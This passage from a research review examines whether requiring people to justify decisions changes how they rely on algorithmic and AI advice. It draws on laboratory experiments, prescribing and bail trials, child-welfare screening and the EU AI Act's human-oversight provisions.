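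A fairness rule that is easy to defend would also explain much of the data. A student might return a favour whenever she receives one, or lend someone whenever her own waiting room is emptier than the agent's. She could state this rule in one sentence at the interview, and following it would take little effort, which fits the workload ratings. If many accountable students chose similar rules, their behaviour should also vary less, as it did when the Leiden students took close to an equal share of the coins. The number of gifts did vary less among the accountable students, and the comparison group's variance was 2.4 times as large. This difference is not statistically significant, however, because with 20 people in each group the ratio would have to reach about 2.5, even if the counts followed a bell curve.

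The decision times fit this explanation less well, since a rule should make decisions quicker once a student has settled on it. To test the explanation, an experimenter could ask students halfway through the game how they decide when to lend, and see whether their answers predict what they do next. Comparing what students gave with what they received would not be enough in Wilkins's version of the game, because his agent copied the student's generosity and nearly everyone's record would look like a fair exchange.

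The remaining possibility is that the prospect of an interview made students nervous. Nervous students might hesitate, treat fewer patients and have more idle staff to give away. They might also feel more frustrated, less successful and less prepared. The accountable students' average ratings differed in that direction on all three measures, but none of the differences was significant. People struggling to keep up might also be expected to report more time pressure and effort, and the accountable students did not. Hesitation would also only give students more opportunity to press the "Give Resource" button, and they would still need a reason to press it.

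The most useful measurement here is how long students took to make routine assignments, when a patient, a room and the right staff were all available and the agent needed nobody. Nervousness should slow both these decisions and the loans. Wider attention might slow routine assignments slightly if students kept glancing at the other panel. Concern about how a loan would sound should slow only the loans. The explanations can also combine. A student might hesitate, notice two idle nurses and lend them because that will make a good answer in the interview. The computer's record should then show staff idle just before they are lent, and more often among the accountable students than among the others.

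## Experiments on advice from algorithms and AI systems

In experiments where an AI system assesses job applicants or chest X-rays, the experimenter usually knows the correct answers and can count how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. Such experiments should therefore be a good way to test whether having to justify decisions improves them.

Few experiments since 2018 seem to have randomly assigned people to justify their use of AI advice, although there may be more in auditing, medicine and public administration. Three experiments come fairly close. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) asked people to shortlist job applicants with the help of a dashboard. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) had radiologists read X-rays. *The buck stops there* (2014) asked students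 whether they would let a software agent book their travel. None of the three tested a language model, and only the first two gave people any advice.

### Less reliance and better reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely on a system appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The share of recommendations they accept does not measure this ability.

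Suppose a clerk has to approve or refuse 100 claims, and an AI system gives her right advice on 80 and wrong advice on 20. Since there are only two options, she decides correctly whenever she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. The invented figures below show how she might behave if she expects no interview, and two ways expecting one might change that.

| The clerk | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
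|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no interview | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| Expects an interview and doubts everything | 56 | 12 | 68 | 64 |
| Expects an interview and checks well | 66 | 2 | 68 | 84 |

In both interview cases she follows 68 recommendations instead of 88, so a researcher who counted only how often she agreed with the system would see the same effect. But if she doubts everything, she catches 4 more of the system's errors and rejects 16 more pieces of good advice, so she makes 12 fewer correct decisions. If she checks well, she makes 8 more. If she followed the system every time, she would make 80 correct decisions, which is more than in two of the three rows.

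She makes one more correct decision for each extra piece of wrong advice she rejects, and one fewer for each extra piece of right advice she rejects. Because this system gives four times as much right advice as wrong, becoming more sceptical improves her accuracy only if her rejection rate for wrong advice rises by more than four times as many percentage points as her rejection rate for right advice. For a system that is right 95 percent of the time, it must rise by more than 19 times as many. This assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal damage. If approving a fraudulent claim is much worse than refusing an honest one, some extra scepticism about advice to approve may be worthwhile even if she makes more mistakes overall.

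Forecasting experiments have the same problem in another form. They often measure "weight on advice", which is how far a person moves from her first forecast towards the system's:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, the registered plan for an experiment that is still running, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) name weight on advice as their main outcome, but they will also measure the size of forecasting errors. They will need both measures because a change in weight on advice can make forecasts better or worse. If a manager first expects to sell 100 units, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130, she has moved three-quarters of the way to the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.75. If the prospect of an interview makes her settle on 120 instead, the weight falls to 0.5. The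 lower forecast is less accurate if actual sales are 150 and more accurate if they are 90.

### Reminding people that a decision is theirs

Kupfer and colleagues recruited 93 people, 90 percent of them full-time students, mostly in psychology. Each participant chose five of ten applicants for each of two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. A dashboard rated each applicant's suitability. For each post, the researchers had made it overrate two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening an applicant's file.

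All the participants read how the dashboard worked, and the 28 in the control group read nothing else. Another 33 also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the assessments. The remaining 32, the responsibility group, read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to face a purely automated decision, that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that "You are responsible for the selection decision." Finally, they read that they would answer questions about their reasoning after the task, but, as in the hospital game, they were never questioned.

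| Average | Control | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first post | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detailed pages opened, second post | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The responsibility group did not check significantly more than the control group or choose significantly better applicants. It chose slightly fewer suitable applicants for the second post. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference between the groups, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, run from 0.3 fewer suitable applicants to 0.4 more for the first post, and from 0.6 fewer to 0.1 more for the second. A gain of half an applicant or more is therefore unlikely, at least in this task.

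The researchers do not report separately how often participants followed the dashboard when it was right and when it was wrong. The number of suitable applicants combines the two. If both overrated applicants were in the dashboard's top five, a participant who copied its ranking would have scored 3. The control group averaged more than 4, so many of its members must have corrected errors without prompting, which left little room for improvement.

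The experiment is less informative about checking. For the first post, the responsibility group opened 2.15 more detailed pages than the control group, with an interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. The error warning added 6.9 pages, which is within that interval, so the two instructions might have been about equally effective. Kupfer and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of *d* = 0.4, but with about 30 people per group, a comparison between two groups has only about a one in three chance of detecting one that size.

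The warning about the machine had only modest success, so the result is limited evidence that such a warning works and a reminder about the person doesn't. Warned participants opened more of the detailed pages for the first post, but for the second their significant increase in effort went into transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not contain the planted errors. They did not choose significantly better applicants for either post. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages generally did choose better applicants (a correlation of 0.49 for the first post and 0.34 for the second). If reading the pages caused this, the extra pages that warned participants opened should have improved their choices for the first post by about a quarter of an applicant. That is close to the observed difference of 0.29, but far too small for an experiment of this size to detect,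 and there was no such gain for the second post.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* also favours warnings, and concludes that they reduce how far people adopt an AI system's bias. In one of its experiments, researchers told some people how often the system made errors, told others how often it was right, and gave a third group no figures. This kind of warning changes what people believe about the system, whereas accountability might change only how much they care about being able to defend the decision.

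### Why a reminder is weaker than a demand

A person who is told only that a decision is her responsibility can accept the dashboard's ranking and feel that she has done her duty, since nobody will ask how she decided. If a manager is going to ask why she turned down the fourth applicant, she needs a reason that she can defend when questioned further. If she says that the dashboard gave him a low score, the manager may ask whether she read his file, and the easiest way to prepare for that question is to read it.

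The responsibility group received both a reminder and a demand, so the experiment doesn't cleanly test either. The reminder took up most of the text, while the demand was one sentence at the end that did not mention who would ask the questions or whether the participant would have to defend anything. Psychology students know that experiments end with questionnaires, and may have expected only that. Wilkins's students were told that a subject-matter expert would interview them, which is probably harder to dismiss.

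The manipulation check can't show whether participants took the sentence seriously. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because data protection law made them feel responsible. The responsibility group agreed more (3.50 against 2.64), but the control group's instructions had not mentioned the law. Nobody asked participants whether they had expected to explain their choices.

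Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the null result. The first is that responsibility for the process of deciding improves performance, but responsibility for the outcome does not. This fits the sentence telling participants they were responsible for the selection, but not the one telling them they would be asked about their reasoning, which is a form of process accountability. The second is that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so the control group may have felt responsible too. The second reason seems more plausible, and it may also apply to the airline pilots.

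Another personnel selection experiment, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, recommends that future researchers ask participants to briefly justify their decisions, to make the participants more conscientious. Asking only a random half of them would test whether justification has this effect, instead of assuming it does, and would take very little extra work.

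### When agreeing is the safer course

Expecting to be questioned could also make people follow an AI system more. Bernstein and colleagues come closest to showing this with professionals, but their experiment varied whether a record was kept and did not require anyone to explain anything.

Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In the first session they worked alone. In the others they also heard what they believed was an AI system's verdict, "normal" or "abnormal", which was right for 78 images and wrong for 12. (The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who had not fully believed the cover story.) The experimenter told them before one of these sessions that the AI results would not be saved, and before another that they would be. In the last session the results would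 also be saved, and a box marked the suspicious area on each image labeled abnormal.

| When the AI verdict was wrong | No AI | AI results not saved | AI results saved | Saved, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 images called "normal") | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded scans (8 images called "abnormal") | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI advice hurt the radiologists' accuracy much more than thinking that the AI results would stay on file did. Still, they ordered more unneeded scans when they thought the results would be kept (*p* = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a radiologist feels safer agreeing with the system if someone might later find out that she overruled it.

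The differences are tiny. Five radiologists each read eight images, which makes 40 readings, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings. For the missed cancers, it is roughly one reading in 20. These conversions are approximate because the percentages come from a statistical model, but a simple comparison of the same readings would be very unlikely to find a difference of two readings statistically significant. The result is best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment.

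Even if the effect is real, keeping the record may not make radiologists worse overall. Someone who wants to avoid visible disagreement would presumably follow more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong advice. The AI gave 78 right verdicts and only 12 wrong ones, so a general tendency to agree might have increased the number of correct decisions. The article's main text reports that correct AI results helped the radiologists, compared with having no AI, but it compares saved with unsaved results only where the advice was wrong.

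Tetlock's acceptability heuristic would lead to the same behaviour if radiologists treated the saved AI verdict like an audience's known opinion. Being interviewed by an expert might have the opposite effect if the radiologist didn't know the expert's opinion of the system. All the radiologists believed that two of the researchers would rank their performance against their colleagues', whether or not the AI results were saved. The comparison therefore shows how keeping a record affects people who already expect to be evaluated.

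In *The buck stops there*, 94 graduate business students read about a software agent called TARA that would book their travel to job interviews and charge the costs to an account. The text varied how closely the university and the employers would monitor the arrangements, and whether the student might have to explain and justify them. It also varied whether TARA needed the student's approval before booking. The students then rated how accountable they felt, how much they trusted the agent and how willing they would be to use it.

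Students who felt more accountable were more willing to hand the task over (*p* = 0.003). Research on managers had suggested the opposite, that accountable people hold on to decisions because they don't want to answer for someone else's mistakes. Feeling accountable explained about 8 percent of the variation in willingness, having to approve the booking about 10 percent, and trust about 33 percent.

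Students who expected to justify their expenses may have wanted something to blame, as the researchers think, or they may have liked the agent simply because its choices were easy to justify. An employer who queries a taxi fare is less likely to object if the university's own system chose the taxi and recorded the cost.

The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and its evidence that accountability caused anything is weak. The published analysis relates willingness to how accountable the students felt, but it doesn't report whether the group that read about justification was more willing than the other group. As with the pilots who felt accountable, temperament could explain both the feeling and the willingness. Nobody delegated a real decision, and the agent never recommended anything, so the experiment has no results on right or wrong advice.

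These findings seem to conflict with the flight simulation, where students who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer automation errors. The results may differ because different decisions were easiest to defend. A student in the simulation could cite a gauge that was always right. A radiologist who overrules the AI on a doubtful shadow can cite only her own judgment, and students booking travel may have had no better argument than the official system's choice. If so, accountability should reduce reliance where people can easily get independent evidence and increase it where the system's advice is their best justification. The hiring experiment does not support this conjecture, because its participants had the applicants' files and the announced questions still made no detectable difference.

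### Answering for the method or for the result

None of these experiments compares process accountability with outcome accountability. The closest evidence is the older finding by Arkes and colleagues that people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to stick to a formula. The same might happen with AI advice. People who must answer for their method, by contrast, can say that they used the approved tool. But if the interviewer asks how they checked the tool's advice, process accountability should make them check it.

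*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) examines how managers weigh advice from an algorithm or a human when making operating and reporting decisions. Managers face more pressure to justify reporting decisions, such as an estimate for a company's accounts. But the two kinds of decision also differ in who reads the result and in the consequences of an error, so a difference in reliance would not by itself show the effect of having to justify a decision.

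Dharanikota and Ilango will vary whether the participant or an outside analytics team is responsible for the AI tool's errors. They call this accountability, but it is closer to responsibility. Their second experiment looks more useful because it separates who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the system's output. Each experiment should have about 400 participants in five groups, several times as many participants as the earlier experiments had. The trial runs until December 2027.

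Studies of whether accountability improves decisions need to measure decision quality directly rather than infer it from how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, participants could choose from one, two, four or six actions. With only one action available, they felt less responsible than with any larger number but made better decisions, presumably mainly because the choice was narrower. All participants answered open questions about their reasoning after every decision. Their answers suggest that they stayed engaged, but the experiment had no comparison group that answered no questions, so it can't show whether explaining their reasoning helped.

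Language models can supply reasons along with a recommendation, unlike aids that give only a suitability score or an "abnormal" label. A person who expects to be interviewed about her decision can therefore give a good answer by repeating the model's reasons, without having checked anything. An interviewer could guard against this by asking which facts she had confirmed herself, or what would have changed her mind.

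To test these possibilities, a researcher could give everyone the same advice and randomly assign people to three groups. One group would be told that they will have to explain how they decided, another that they will have to answer for how many of their decisions turn out right, and the third would be told neither. The researcher should report how often each group follows right advice and how often it follows wrong advice. If each person received only one piece of wrong advice, the study would need about 80 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 60 percent in the share who follow it. Giving each person several pieces of wrong advice would reduce the number of people needed, but too many would make the system look unreliable, and people might then stop following it whether or not they expected to explain themselves.

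## Evidence from workplaces where decisions must be justified

Employees have to justify decisions week after week, often to people they will see again, and they learn what happens if they don't bother, whereas a student in a laboratory study expects an interview that will be over within the hour. But employers rarely choose at random who has to give reasons, so workplace evidence is mostly harder to interpret than laboratory evidence, though antibiotic prescribing is an exception.

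### Doctors who had to explain a prescription

Antibiotics do nothing for most colds and coughs, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways of discouraging this in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All 248 clinicians received some education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to have none, one, two or all three of the measures for 18 months.

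In the "accountable justification" practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to type a reason, which went into the patient's record. If they left the box empty, "No justification given" appeared in the record. They could cancel the order without writing anything. A second measure showed clinicians a list of other treatments on screen. A third was a regular email comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

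| Practices | Inappropriate prescribing at start | At month 18 | Change compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Having to give a reason prevented about 7 unnecessary prescriptions per 100 visits, beyond the fall in the control practices. The trial covered almost 17,000 visits and studied professionals treating their own patients, so it shows much more convincingly than any of the laboratory experiments that having to justify decisions can change them.

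The control practices' rate also fell by 11 points, more than the effect of any measure. This may be partly because the clinicians had received education and knew that researchers were studying their prescribing. In a small earlier trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, all the clinicians completed an educational module. Their prescribing rate for illnesses that don't need antibiotics also fell, from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year, but none of the three measures had a significant effect on it. Without a control group, researchers might have credited the measures with the whole fall.

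Meeker and colleagues assigned the measures at random, so the justification prompt very probably caused the extra 7 points. It is less clear which part of the prompt did so, because it interrupted clinicians, reminded them of the guideline, gave them a small chore and let colleagues read their reasoning. The list of other treatments also interrupted clinicians but did not require a reason, and its estimated effect was only 2 points smaller. The intervals overlap so much that requiring a reason may have added a lot to the effect of the interruption or almost nothing. Some clinicians may also have avoided the prompt by entering a different diagnosis, which would lower the measured rate without changing anyone's treatment.

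### After the prompts stopped

The antibiotic trial partly answers Wilkins's question about how long such effects last, at least when people are repeatedly asked to justify their decisions. The prompt was still working after 18 months, so the clinicians had not simply learned to type a few meaningless words and carry on as before.

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed prescribing for another 12 months after the measures ended. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent, while the rate in the control practices fell from about 14 to 12 percent. The gap between them therefore shrank from about 8 points to about 2, so roughly three-quarters of the benefit had gone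 within a year. (These starting rates differ slightly from the final rates in the original trial, perhaps because the researchers calculated them in a different way.)

The effect of peer comparison lasted better. The rate among clinicians who had received the emails rose from 4.8 to 6.3 percent, and they kept more than half of their advantage over the control practices. This may be because the emails changed what clinicians believed about normal practice, and those beliefs could persist after the emails stopped. The prompt may only have made each prescription more trouble to write while it was in place.

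The effect of peer comparison is not permanent either. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices that had received education and similar feedback. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 35.2 to 23.0 percent during the programme, then rose to 28.9 percent in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, undoing about half of the improvement. The study compared three periods without random assignment, so other changes over those years could have contributed.

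Linder suggested that clinics might keep the measures permanently, since they cost little. That seems reasonable for antibiotics. It also means we can learn little from the hospital game, with its one announced interview, about a workplace that holds interviews every month, and even less about one that has stopped holding them.

### A reason or a reminder?

A later trial came closer to separating the effect of having to give a reason from the effect of a reminder. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) randomised 48 clinics in Pennsylvania and Utah. It studied patients who had new back pain, headaches or similar complaints and had not taken opioids for a year. In every clinic, including the control clinics, ordering an opioid triggered a drug safety alert with a short version of the guideline.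 In half of the clinics, the clinician also had to type a reason that would be visible in the record. Half of the clinics, chosen separately, were to receive monthly emails comparing their clinicians with others.

Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2 percent of patients in the control clinics and 3.6 percent in the clinics that had only the justification prompt. After adjustment for differences between clinics, the prompt was associated with 26 percent lower odds of a prescription, but the 95 percent interval runs from 54 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The prompt might therefore have halved the odds or had no effect. The researchers had planned for a prescribing rate of about 20 percent, but the actual rate was 3.1 percent, so they had far fewer prescriptions to compare.

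The demand for a justification was also weaker than in the antibiotic trial. The committees that oversaw the clinics' computer systems did not want the record to show that a clinician had given no reason, so leaving the box empty added nothing to the record. There were 703 opioid prescriptions, but clinicians went ahead after an alert only 394 times, so many prescriptions may have bypassed the prompt.

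Clinics assigned to the comparison emails had 40 percent lower odds of prescribing an opioid, and Kraemer and colleagues conclude that the emails reduced prescribing. But the difference was just as large in the first months of the trial, before anyone had sent an email. The groups probably differed from the start, which can easily happen with only 12 clinics in each, and the researchers could not obtain accurate earlier data to correct for it. A similar chance difference could have hidden an effect of the justification prompt or made a useless prompt look promising.

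Both trials tested rule-based alerts, which matched a drug with a diagnosis or a patient's history and did not estimate how a particular patient would fare. The correct decision is the same for most coughs, so a clinician who follows the rule more often usually decides better. Some of a predictive aid's recommendations, however, are wrong, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If having to give a reason makes people follow such an aid 7 percentage points more often, their decisions could improve or get worse.

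The clinicians in the antibiotic trial also knew what the people behind the prompt wanted. In Tetlock's terms, they faced an audience with known views, and they could go along with it without criticizing their own reasoning. The trial is therefore good evidence that people conform to a standard when they have to explain departing from it, but not evidence that they think harder.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

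In both trials, clinicians who followed the guideline never had to explain themselves. Many workplaces treat decision aids the same way. An employee who accepts the recommendation clicks once, while one who overrides it must give a reason or find a supervisor. Managers have a clear reason to question only overrides, which are rare enough to review and may reveal faults in the aid. But this also rewards employees for accepting the recommendation, because they avoid the extra work of justifying an override.

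Suppose a benefits clerk believes that the aid's recommendation in a case is right with probability *p*. If she follows it and it is wrong, she takes an amount of blame *F*. If she overrides it and it was right, she takes an amount *D*. Writing a reason for the override costs her *r* in time and trouble. Her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F* if she follows the aid and *pD* + *r* if she overrides it, so a clerk who cares only about these costs overrides when

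*p* < (*F* − *r*) / (*F* + *D*)

With some invented numbers, the rule has the following effects:

| Arrangement | *F* | *D* | *r* | She overrides if she thinks the aid is more likely to be wrong than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to give reasons | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Overrides need a reason | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Overrides need a reason, and the aid takes half the blame when she follows it | 5 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
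| Every decision needs an equally demanding reason | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% |

In the third arrangement, the clerk follows the aid even when she thinks it is probably wrong. In 100 cases where she correctly estimates a 70 percent chance that the aid is wrong, she will make about 70 mistakes by following it, compared with about 30 if she overrode it every time. An ordinary record of overrides would not show the extra 40 mistakes, because she never overrode the aid.

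In the last arrangement, *r* appears on both sides and cancels out. This works only if agreeing is as hard to justify as disagreeing. If "the program recommended it" counts as a reason, the arrangement works like the second or third, except that the clerk has an extra box to fill in.

Requiring a reason only for overrides also gives a worker little incentive to check the recommendation. She can accept it without opening the file and never have to explain herself, whereas if she finds a problem and overrides it, she has to fill in a form. The flight-simulation students who were accountable for their accuracy did have an incentive to check, since they might have to defend agreeing with the monitor too.

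Requiring reasons only for overrides can still be sensible. People may be too confident in their own judgment, and a clerk who thinks the aid has a 55 percent chance of being wrong may be overestimating that chance. If so, making her explain herself would prevent some bad overrides. Whether the rule helps overall depends on how good her overrides would have been. An employer could find out by reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those where she agreed with the aid. A better trial would have some offices give reasons only for overrides and others give reasons for a random sample of decisions, and then compare their errors.

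### Judges and recommended bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. In Kentucky, a court officer calls the judge, describes the case and gets a decision within minutes. From March 2011, the officer could also report the result of a fixed checklist, which rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. A law that took effect that June required the officer to report the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

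Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Recommendations were not assigned at random, but high-risk cases received none, so they could serve as a comparison group. In low- and moderate-risk cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. Near the boundary between moderate and high risk, where defendants were much alike, the recommendation increased release without money bail by about 6 percentage points, from 16 percent.

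Some judges might have started using the risk levels only when the law made them part of every call. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases, based on how they had treated cases on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

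Albright's explanation is that the legislature's recommendation to release let judges share the blame for releases that went badly, which corresponds to a lower *F* in the formula. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can show that she was wrong to keep someone in jail who would have behaved well. Albright also mentions a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a low bail that did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. This illustrates a high *D*, though it is only an anecdote.

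The data suggest that the recommendations did more than inform judges about risk, since most judges already had the risk levels. They do not show that judges followed the recommendations to avoid blame. Judges may have taken the recommendation as the will of the legislature, or it may have changed their idea of a normal decision. The requirement to give a reason also began at the same time as the recommendation, so the study cannot separate their effects. The requirement probably contributed less, since judges had to say so little, but having to say even a few words to a court officer could make someone hesitate.

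It certainly did not make overriding rare. If the rate of release without money bail rose from 31 to about 46 percent, judges were still departing from the recommendation in more than half of low- and moderate-risk cases. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63 to 67 percent, when it would have risen by 37 points if the judges had always followed the recommendation. (This share was higher to begin with because some people can pay money bail.)

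In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. A judge can easily say "flight risk" about anyone, so a requirement that such a phrase satisfies would do little to expose this difference. Detecting it requires comparing judges' decisions across many cases, as Albright did.

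### Job centres and child welfare

Polish job centres seem to show the opposite pattern. For several years from 2014, they used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile if they justified the change, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The need to justify a change may have discouraged them, but they may also have trusted the computer, lacked time or worried about their supervisors. Clerks who entered the answers could perhaps also steer the result, so that they had nothing to override. Nobody randomised the requirement, so the low rate cannot show how much the requirement mattered. The contrast with Kentucky suggests that whether people must give a reason matters less than how much trouble it causes them and what happens to those who give one.

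In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which families the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who did not want an investigation had to get a supervisor's approval.

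The county later found that a fault had produced some wrong scores, mainly because the tool read parts of a family's history as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had seen. Staff declined to investigate 34 percent of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 43 percent of those whose correct score would not have produced it. Staff also noticed risk that the tool had missed. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others.

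The staff did take the tool into account. Families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label had a 58 percent chance of being investigated before the county introduced the tool and a 71 percent chance afterwards. Later outcomes also support the staff's judgment reasonably well. Among the families they investigated with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

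The study does not show that requiring a supervisor's approval was harmless or that it made staff more careful, because all staff worked under the same rule and nobody knows how often they would have overridden the label without it. They still investigated 57 percent of the families who had the label by mistake, and some of those investigations may have happened because arguing with a supervisor was too much trouble. Asking a supervisor could also make overriding safer for staff than writing down a reason, because the supervisor shares blame that the worker would otherwise bear alone if a child came to harm.

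The errors were also not randomly assigned. They affected families with certain kinds of records, who may have differed from other families in ways that staff could hear on the phone. Staff could also have corrected for an error without knowing about it, by giving weight to the call and to the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to those records mattered, as did the staff's experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. This fits the conjecture that people depart from an aid more readily when they have independent evidence to point to. New staff who have only worked with the score might do worse.

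People may also correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other. In the highest band of scores, Allegheny staff investigated families less often if their score was too high, but in lower bands they adjusted little for overestimates. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland, who sometimes received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

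### Civil servants and the standard they answer for

In a bureaucracy, having to justify a decision often means showing that it followed the rules. Aleksovska (2021), in *Accountable for What?*, tested whether people decide differently when they must account for following detailed rules instead of for their own judgment. In her first experiment, 151 public administration graduates, most of them civil servants, chose which of three projects to combat plastic waste should get funding. They also wrote a justification that they knew researchers would read. Aleksovska randomly assigned them to rely on their professional experience, general criteria or detailed criteria.

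Everyone in the experiment had to justify their choice, so it compares standards of accountability rather than accountability with no accountability. Aleksovska expected detailed rules to make people put in less effort but decide more impartially. People with and without rules did not differ significantly in how long they took, how much they wrote or how complex their reasoning was. Contrary to her expectation, people without rules agreed with one another significantly more than people with rules did.

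She repeated the comparison with 84 students in classrooms, leaving out the general criteria. To make the demand for justification more serious, she told them that the experimenter would pick some of them to explain their choice to the class. Students with detailed rules wrote significantly shorter justifications, which fits the idea that a rule provides a ready-made defence. But they did not decide significantly faster, and they again agreed with one another less than students without rules did.

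The disagreement is odd, since the rules left little room for interpretation. Perhaps most people without rules liked the same project, while the rules favoured another and only some participants followed them. If so, being accountable for following the rules did not guarantee that people would apply them, even when they expected someone to read their reasons. The students may also have paid little attention to their instructions, since those with detailed criteria were not significantly more likely than the others to say they had specific criteria to follow.

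Both experiments were too small to detect modest effects reliably. The first had a 75 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and the second had a 59 percent chance. The participants had little at stake and made a single decision without an automated aid. By contrast, a civil servant who processes benefit claims may have to answer every day for how she applies the same rules, and may lose her job over it. Still, the shorter justifications are some evidence that people who can cite an official procedure will do little more than cite it.

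## What overseers answer for under law, liability and blame

A person who oversees an automated system at work may be responsible for watching it, and the computer may record every click, but she is not accountable if she never has to explain her decisions to anyone. The European Union's new rules on AI deal mostly with duties and records. Her manager, or a lawyer after someone has been harmed, is more likely to ask for her reasons.

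### Duties to oversee, record and explain

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing, migration and the courts. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable an overseer to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to make these things possible but doesn't oblige the overseer to do any of them.

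Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the organisation using the system (the deployer) must choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give her the necessary support. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. These logs may show what the system recommended, but they need not include the overseer's reasons for accepting it. A lawsuit can begin much more than six months after a decision, and unless another law requires longer storage, the deployer might by then have no log to check her account against.

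Under *Article 86* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system has the right to have the deployer explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The deployer owes this explanation, and its legal department could write it without speaking to the overseer. If the deployer always asks the overseer for her reasons, she becomes accountable in practice, although the law does not require it.

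The Act's rules for police come closest to demanding a justification. Police who want to find a suspect by running facial recognition on recorded footage generally need permission from a judge or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The authority reviews the request to use the system, but nobody has to question the officer who later accepts a match.

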